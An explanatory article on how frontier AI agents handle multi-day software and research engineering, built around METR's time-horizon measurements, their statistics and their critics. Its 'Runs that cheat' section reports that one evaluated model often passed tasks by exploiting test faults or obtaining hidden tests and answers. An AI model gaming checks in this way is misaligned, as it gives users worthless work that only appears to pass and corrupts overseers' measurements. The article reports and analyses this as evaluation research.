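# Frontier AI Models on Multi-Day Software and Research Engineering Projects

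## What counts as a multi-day engineering project

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose language models of their day. They learn from very large amounts of text and produce text and code on request. In late 2026, the leading public models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies use such models for software engineering (building and changing programs that other people rely on) and research engineering (writing and running the code behind machine-learning experiments). The models do well on many short, clearly stated tasks in both fields. It is harder to establish how well they do on projects that take a skilled person several days, partly because researchers use similar names for rather different measurements.

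A language model by itself only produces text. To do engineering work, it needs software called a scaffold, which passes its output to tools such as a terminal or a file editor, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. A language model that works in this loop until it submits a result is called an agent. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, METR therefore tries out a new model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable scaffold before the real test.

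The scaffold also manages the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The request, the files the agent has opened, the output of every command and the agent's earlier reasoning all share that space. Everything fits on a short job, but on a long one the scaffold may have to drop or condense older material.

### An invented project

Suppose a firm runs a search engine for farm machinery repair manuals. The product manager messages an engineer who joined last month, saying that search has become slow, that customers say the results have been worse since spring, and that it would be good to fix this before the next release.

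The message contains no target, so the engineer spends the first day finding out what "slow" and "worse" mean. She learns from the support desk that long queries take four seconds and that most complaints about quality come from German customers. Nobody has a measure of result quality, so she collects 200 old searches and marks the right manual for each by hand. She then proposes halving the waiting time and returning at least as many correct first results as in March, and the manager accepts.

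The engineer spends the second day on 60,000 lines of old code, and two of the people who wrote it have left. One function accounts for a third of the waiting time. It re-sorts the results to put safety recalls first, as the law requires, but the code doesn't show the reason. Deleting the function seems like an easy improvement until a colleague mentions the requirement at lunch.

On the third day she has to choose between two designs. A cache of answers to common queries would be quick to build, but its answers would go stale whenever a manual changed. A smaller ranking model would take longer to build and would need retraining every few months. The choice depends on who will maintain the system next year, which she can't learn from the code. She chooses the smaller model because a colleague already retrains two other models.

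The first training run takes all night and produces a model that is fast but bad at German. The second, with more German text, runs out of memory and crashes at three in the morning. While looking into the German results, she finds that the spring decline came from an April change in how the software splits manuals into passages, and had nothing to do with ranking. The new version breaks long German words in two. She fixes this with twenty lines of code, and a third run meets the goal by the end of day five.

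On day six she submits the change for review, with all tests passing. The maintainer, who is responsible for that part of the code, sends it back because it should be two separate changes, it adds a library that the security team would have to vet, and it lacks instructions for whoever is on call when the model fails at night. She spends day seven addressing these points, and the maintainer accepts the change. Engineers call a change mergeable when a maintainer would accept it as it stands, so hers was working a day before it was mergeable.

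This is one long task rather than many short ones because each step depends on what she learned in the earlier ones. METR makes the same distinction. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Agents had trouble with this kind of work early on. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that they often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for any single step.

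### The same work as a test task

A researcher who wanted to test agents on this material would probably use only a small part of it. The agent would get a folder with the ranking script and the 200 marked searches, and an instruction to halve the script's running time without losing a correct result. A skilled engineer might need two hours. A second script would then measure speed and accuracy and return a pass or a fail. Grading by tests or a metric, without a person judging the work, is called automatic scoring.

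The test leaves out most of the work that took up the seven days. The agent is given a target and a folder containing everything relevant, it can check an attempt in seconds, and no maintainer reads its code. The test's author has also already decided that the problem lies in ranking, so the agent cannot discover that it lies elsewhere.

Test tasks vary widely in length. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein says that picking the file most likely to contain a password from a handful of file names takes a person a few seconds. Writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the longest tasks is to restore a neural network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, after someone has scrambled them. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to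 do decently well on such tasks, even though the goal is clear from the start.

One practical reason Rein gives for the focus on programming is that a program can often check code, whereas it is very hard to write one that can tell whether a piece of fiction is any good. Volume is also a factor, since METR runs each task six times per model, about a thousand runs in all, and its staff closely read only the runs that look suspicious.

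The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the need for mechanical pass-or-fail grading makes AI benchmarks in general favor cut-and-dried tasks over the mess of real work. METR does not dispute this. It calls its own tasks much "cleaner" than paid work and reports that agents did worse on the messier ones. Messiness here covers features such as unclear goals, changing surroundings and slow or missing feedback, and the invented project has all of them.

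A task can last for days and still be well defined, though. OpenAI relied on this distinction between length and messiness in September 2026, when it announced that it had an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Such a system could plausibly take over the training runs of days four and five, but someone else would first have to turn the manager's message into a goal.

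### Whose hours

A "two-hour task" is one that takes a skilled person two hours. This figure usually comes from a human baseline, which records the times or scores of skilled people who attempted the same tasks. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. Rein points out that people picked at random would be a poor comparison because they don't do such tasks in real life. METR uses the professionals' times to calculate an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the agent will complete with a stated probability. A week-long task likewise means a working week of about forty hours.

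How long the agent runs is a separate measure. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, in large part because they can often write in one go what a person builds up by trial and error. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon may therefore need only an hour or two for an eight-hour task. Agents can also run for a long time and achieve little. In September 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that this number measures running time and leaves out whether the experiments succeeded, so it doesn't show that research tripled. Similarly, the overnight training run in the invented project takes ten hours of machine time but only five minutes of the engineer's time.

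Human working time depends on who does the work. METR advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Such a low-context worker is skilled but new to the project, while a maintainer remembers years of conversations and knows things about the code that no document records. METR therefore expects its baseline times to overstate how long professionals need for equivalent work in their own jobs. The maintainer of the search engine would have known about the safety recalls and might have suspected the April change at once, which could have cut the seven days to three. An agent that keeps up with the contractor may still be well behind the maintainer, so a claim that AI can do "a week of work" means little unless we know which worker would need a week.

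According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon calculation took contractors eight hours or less. The older figures therefore need caution, because much of what researchers measured in 2025 was work a contractor could finish in a day.

### Three questions that people run together

To test whether an agent can finish tasks alone, researchers give it the tasks, leave it to work and check what share it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The only human comparison is the estimate of how long a person would have taken.

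Testing whether an agent beats an expert given the same number of hours requires a graded score, such as the final speed of a program, because many research tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent can complete a job and still lose to an expert who does it better. The result may also depend on how many hours are allowed, since a fast worker who soon runs out of ideas will lead at first and then fall behind.

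Some studies test whether people work faster with an agent. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the pilot shows how much the better model added, but not how either group would have done without AI. A 2025 METR trial did compare work with and without AI tools and found that experienced developers took longer with them, but the models it used are now long out of date.

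The answers can differ within a single project. An agent given only the product manager's message might speed up the ranking but never find the change made in April, and so fail at the project on its own. It might still do better than the engineer over the same two days of training runs. With the agent's help, she might finish in four days, or she might lose a day checking plausible code that the maintainer then rejects.

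### The position in December 2026

By December 2026, agents could finish some clearly specified tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, based on METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), in which most of the human times are estimates. In March 2025, the best models completed tasks of around 50 minutes about half the time (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the figure for Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours. Agents were less capable at work that depends on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom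 America, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

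## How time horizons are measured at 50 and 80 percent reliability

The 12 hours quoted for Opus 4.6 is its 50% horizon, the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which for Opus 4.6 is only about an hour. Both numbers come from a single curve, so you can use them to calculate the predicted success rate for a task of any other length.

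### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind METR's March 2025 announcement, describes the method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks. HCAST, a varied collection of software tasks, supplied 97, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven hard research engineering problems in machine learning, each eight hours long. The other 66 are single steps from a developer's day that take between one and 30 seconds. The researchers wrote these because early models could complete little else. GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% horizon of two seconds.

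One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from example files how to convert one data format into another, then write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The target is 30 times the original speed, with all functions preserved.

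Many HCAST tasks belong to families of similar tasks. To keep any one family from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Timing the experts

The original paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts by METR's paid experts, totaling 2,529 hours. People often failed at the longer tasks, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded.

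METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three people finish in 3, 4 and 18 hours, the product is 216 and its cube root is 6, so METR would treat this as a six-hour task. The ordinary average would be 8 hours 20 minutes, because the 18-hour time raises it more. Someone who gave up after ten hours would not count. If METR has no successful time for a task, a researcher estimates its length, as happened with 21 of the original tasks.

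RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, so METR uses a different rule for them. It fixes their length at eight hours and sets the pass mark at the average score people reached in seven to nine hours of work.

### Running the agents

The same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. METR stops any run that reaches its limit on time or text processed, and scores each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance, and any run below it, however close, counts as a failure. An agent that passes six runs out of eight has a success rate of 75% on that task.

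Success rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Across the models in the paper, the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success, which is the main justification for summarizing an agent's ability as a length of time.

### Fitting the curve

For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with human time along the bottom and the probability of success up the side. With logarithms to base 2, the equation is:

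P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each agent separately, METR finds the values of h₅₀ and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

When t equals h₅₀, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability is one half. Because the equation uses logarithms, each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β), whether the increase is from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

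An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the expression inside σ has to equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h₅₀ · 2^(−ln 4/β)

The larger β is, the steeper the curve and the closer together the two horizons are. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) writes the same equation with natural logarithms, which makes its β about 1.44 times as large but doesn't change the horizons.

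### A worked example

That analysis gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. If we round these to 12 hours and one hour, their ratio is 12. The base-2 logarithm of 12 is about 3.58, so β is 1.39 divided by 3.58, or about 0.39. With this β, the odds of success fall by roughly a third each time a task's length doubles.

For a 40-hour task, which would fill a person's working week, the difference log₂ 12 − log₂ 40 is about −1.74. Multiplying by 0.39 gives about −0.68, and σ(−0.68) is about 0.34. The curve therefore gives Opus 4.6 about a one-in-three chance of completing the task. This is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

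GPT-5, which METR tested in August 2025, had a steeper curve than Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025) quotes METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. The ratio between the two horizons is about 5.5, which makes β about 0.57. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is about 12. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models were similar to GPT-5, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

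On these figures, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew less than 2.5-fold. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task suite in between and thinks its curve may set recent 80% horizons too low. But the improvement for a user who needs dependable results was probably smaller than the headline fivefold increase.

### When to check the work

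Suppose a manager gives Opus 4.6 twenty tasks that would each take a person an hour, which is about the model's 80% horizon. She should expect about four failures, but she can't tell from the curve which tasks will fail. She can safely skip checking the work only if a failure would do little harm or would soon be noticed. An hour is also about the length at which METR's tasks start to resemble jobs that someone might pay for separately.

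About half of the attempts at twelve-hour tasks would fail. She would have to plan to check every attempt and to have someone free to do the work when one fails.

Delegating can still save time at 50%, or even below it. Suppose that she could do a task herself in t hours, that a check takes c hours and always gives the right verdict, and that a failed attempt is worthless. Delegating then costs her c hours for the check plus, with probability 1 − p, the t hours of doing the task after all. On average this is less than t whenever c is less than p times t. For Opus 4.6, the curve gives these limits:

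| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success | Longest check that still saves time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 13 minutes |
| 1 hour | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 4 hours | 65% | 2.6 hours |
| 12 hours | 50% | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 40% | 9.7 hours |
| 40 hours | 34% | 13.5 hours |

The longer the task, the more time she can spend on a check, even though the agent fails more often. On a 40-hour job, she could spend a day and a half reviewing the agent's attempt and still save time on average. The most important assumption is that the check always gives the right verdict. A script can determine within minutes whether a program runs faster and still produces the same output. But in the search-engine project, a reviewer who didn't know the rule about safety recalls might spend two days on the code and still approve a change that broke that rule. "Success" in the table also means only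 that the attempt passed METR's automatic scoring, and a maintainer may want more than that.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and an agent's reliability can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore have helped with only about a third of the tasks. For the same reason, someone who gives an agent the same kind of job every week will soon be able to predict its success better from their own results than from any horizon.

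For many purposes even 80% is too low, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. With β at 0.39, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 90% horizon of 14 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 11 seconds. The 99% figure is too unreliable to plan around because it comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

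### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 days. The paper found that the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do some tasks that take experts hours but were reliable only on tasks of up to a few minutes.

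In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and revised 53 others. Most of the tasks it changed or dropped had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy for an agent to pass with a trick. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty at the top of the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

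The new suite also made progress look faster. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

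A doubling time means little without the starting year of its trend. The original chart, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America's report on the November 2026 update gives that chart's doubling time as four months, which fits the post-2023 trend in Time Horizon 1.1.

Opus 4.6 reached the limits of the new suite within weeks. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep curves and made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell to 12 hours. Even after the correction, Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

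The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks left that Opus 4.6 fails, and METR needs enough of them to locate the point where an agent fails half the time. Of 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. In the same update, METR noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the model's horizon is best read as 16 hours or more.

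Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on November 20, 2026, and its title describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". By then, METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and some that were more open-ended. Faisal, crediting the news site The Information, reports a week-long horizon for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that pace, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 40 in a little over six months, so a week-long horizon by autumn is roughly what one would have expected from the Opus 4.6 result in February.

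The table follows the 50% horizon through these updates. The first four values are METR's recalculations of January 2026, made before the March correction.

| First reported | Model | 50% horizon | Task suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
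| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (corrected) | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 16 hours or more | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | November 2026 suite |

An agent's 80% horizon depends on β as well as on its 50% horizon. If a model's 50% horizon were a 40-hour working week and 12 times its 80% horizon, the ratio for Opus 4.6, it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 3 hours 20 minutes. With GPT-5's ratio of 5.5, the limit would be about seven hours. In either case, a manager who wanted four successes in five would have to split the week's work into tasks of a day or less.

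Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing are more reliable than any single horizon estimate. If METR picks tasks that are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon will be too low, but the slope of the line through them barely changes. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while the horizons changed much more.

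Extending the trend is riskier. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that horizons would pass a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If horizons instead doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, they would pass that mark in the summer of 2027. Individual forecasts have missed in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, which proved too low. In March she raised it to more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, well above the 40 hours reported in November.

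Cotra also doubts that the measure keeps its meaning at such lengths. A team can divide up a month-long project, unlike the debugging of one failing test, and may even benefit from writing down how the parts fit together. If most large projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some assigning the work and others carrying it out. One of her colleagues has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Cotra thinks dividing up the work probably won't be enough on its own, because people on a project rely on a shared sense of the whole that no list of tickets captures. She suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might itself be a two-month task.

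## How far the time-horizon figures can be trusted

Outside critics and METR's own staff have found many weaknesses in the time-horizon figures, some large enough to halve a model's horizon. How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the figures are used for, because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

### Few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more, which helps explain why the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Running an agent on the same tasks again adds little information, because its results tend to repeat. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that when an AI attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

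A handful of tasks can move a horizon by hours. METR reported in March 2026 that about 15% of the suite was public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. RE-Bench accounts for almost all of this drop. On four of the five problems, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in half its runs or fewer, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimization, which RE-Bench tests, so its horizon depended heavily on METR's decision to include those problems.

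The blogger shash42 made a similar point in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). During 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to four, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training on such material. Since the topics were public, a company could also raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. shash42 doesn't accuse any company of doing this to improve its place on the chart.

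METR largely accepts the complaint about numbers. In a January note (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote that the team had done the minimum work needed to establish the trend because tasks and human baselines were very expensive. By then, the shortage of tasks longer than two hours had become a problem.

### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the gap counts as a large error, and the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to reduce it. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

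METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. METR then tried other reasonable curves, which for recent models lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

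METR tested which curve predicts best by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version beats METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. METR has too few tasks to estimate a separate steepness for each model reliably.

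Some critics think the 80% horizons are too high. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that they are too high by roughly a factor of ten. He argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. However, Nguyen and Fithian also built a model that averages over this variation, and for the strongest AIs its success curves were almost the same as those of the shared-steepness version. This makes a tenfold error for those AIs hard to believe.

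### Does twice as long mean twice as hard?

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard each question is from who gets it right. They used the results of 26 AIs to estimate the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks, then compared it with the time people need.

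Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people needed, except between two and 30 minutes, where it barely rose at all. An AI that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones, but the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger improvement. Correcting for this matters most for six AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and moves some of their estimates outside METR's original 95% intervals. It makes almost no difference to the estimates for the strongest AIs. But doubling times that start in 2023 include the stretch from two to 30 minutes, so part of the growth they measure was unusually easy to achieve.

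Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, this plot was almost identical to METR's chart, and closer to it than their own corrected time horizons were. METR's figures may therefore be more reliable for ranking AIs and comparing the gaps between them than for the number of hours they assign to each AI.

The conversion into hours also makes small differences in test scores look large. A commenter on shash42's post noted that Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice as long. METR can defend the doubling on the grounds that the additional successes tend to be on tasks that take people much longer. But human time isn't always a good guide to difficulty. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between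 a job's price and a model's success rate, and he doesn't know why.

### How long people really take

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin criticizes the human times most strongly. By his estimate, METR had about three successful attempts per task, from people it had recruited mostly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so people earned more by working more slowly. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but the speed bonus went only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin also cites METR's observation that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

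One critic gives most weight to a comparison in the appendix to METR's paper. On real issues from METR's own code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. If the same ratio applied to the whole suite, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. METR replies that its horizons describe a worker with little prior context on the project. That is a fair description of what it measured, but many readers of the chart will have had a company's own engineers in mind.

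Even for low-context workers, the times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 hours for the hard version.

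Random errors in estimates of task length can inflate a model's time horizon rather than cancel out. Some tasks are among the longest in the suite only because someone overestimated their length, and an agent that passes one gets too much credit. METR's rough correction cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR can't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.

Other corrections raise the horizons. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis counted failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. ErnestScribbler also estimated that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's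 horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

Doubling times barely changed in Witkin's analysis, but he doubts that they are reliable. If specialists save little time on a five-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one, the long tasks are much shorter than METR thinks, and horizons have grown more slowly than reported. ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and horizons would have grown faster than reported. He has asked METR for the data to check this.

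Kwa thinks such errors can't change the long-run trend much, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. He is less confident about the acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that were eight hours or longer.

Like models, people fail more often on longer tasks, and a fixed 50% threshold doesn't account for this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes finding the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's paid experts. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But the result depends heavily on why the experts failed. If many of them gave up for reasons unrelated to the task, this measure makes the models look better than they are.

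### Runs that cheat

METR's scores also depend on what it does when an agent passes a task dishonestly. It classes a run as cheating if the agent exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids, for instance by getting hold of hidden tests or answers. METR (2026) found more of this in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June, than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate changed enormously with the treatment of these runs:

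| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Runs in which the model cheated are usually counted as failures. This suits someone who wants the work done, because a program that only appears to pass is useless to them. But it may understate the model's capability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding these runs avoids that problem but removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

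METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That may well be right, but because the conclusion relies on the trend, it can't also be evidence for the trend.

The usual rule also works only if METR notices the cheating, because any cheating it misses counts as a success. With so few long tasks, a few such mistakes would be enough to change a leading model's horizon.

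### What the November 2026 tasks change

The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November help most with the shortage of long tasks, since a week-long horizon now falls within the range of the data. The more open-ended ones partly address Witkin's and METR's complaint that the older tasks were too tidy. Some of the new tasks need human graders. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff rated recent models' attempts at designing evaluations "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Grades like these are harder to convert into a number of hours.

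The human times remain a weakness, because most of them are estimates. If METR's researchers estimate week-long jobs no better than they did shorter ones, a task they put at 40 hours could easily take 20 or 80. Averaging across tasks will partly cancel the errors on single tasks, but it won't correct a shared tendency to guess too high or too low.

The problem that Nguyen and Fithian found in tasks of two to 30 minutes could also recur in longer tasks. They warn that beyond the range of the old suite, difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans. If a 100-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a 30-hour one, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in ability.

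### The trend, the level and the gap

The evidence for rapid growth is strong. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. Another commenter got a similar result with a method that assumes no particular curve. The METR employee explained that the growth is exponential because the tasks' lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores on them have risen at a steady rate. Shash42, who could reproduce the trend from overall scores alone, thinks this makes the exponential almost automatic. But the trend still required scores to keep rising, and shash42 accepted that the choice of curve probably doesn't matter.

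METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found broadly similar trends on other benchmarks, though the data were noisy. In a reply to readers of the news site Transformer, Witkin objected that many of those benchmarks also rely on guesses of how long the tasks take humans, and that AI companies train their models for all of them. The similar trends are therefore weaker evidence for METR's figures than the number of benchmarks suggests.

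The pace of growth is less certain than the growth itself, particularly over short periods. In METR's figures, the 50% horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. METR's correction for noisy human times hardly affects models before Opus 4.5 but lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, which lengthens the doubling time to nearly four months. Moss's argument that several trends fit the past equally well is also a good reason not to rely on projections years ahead.

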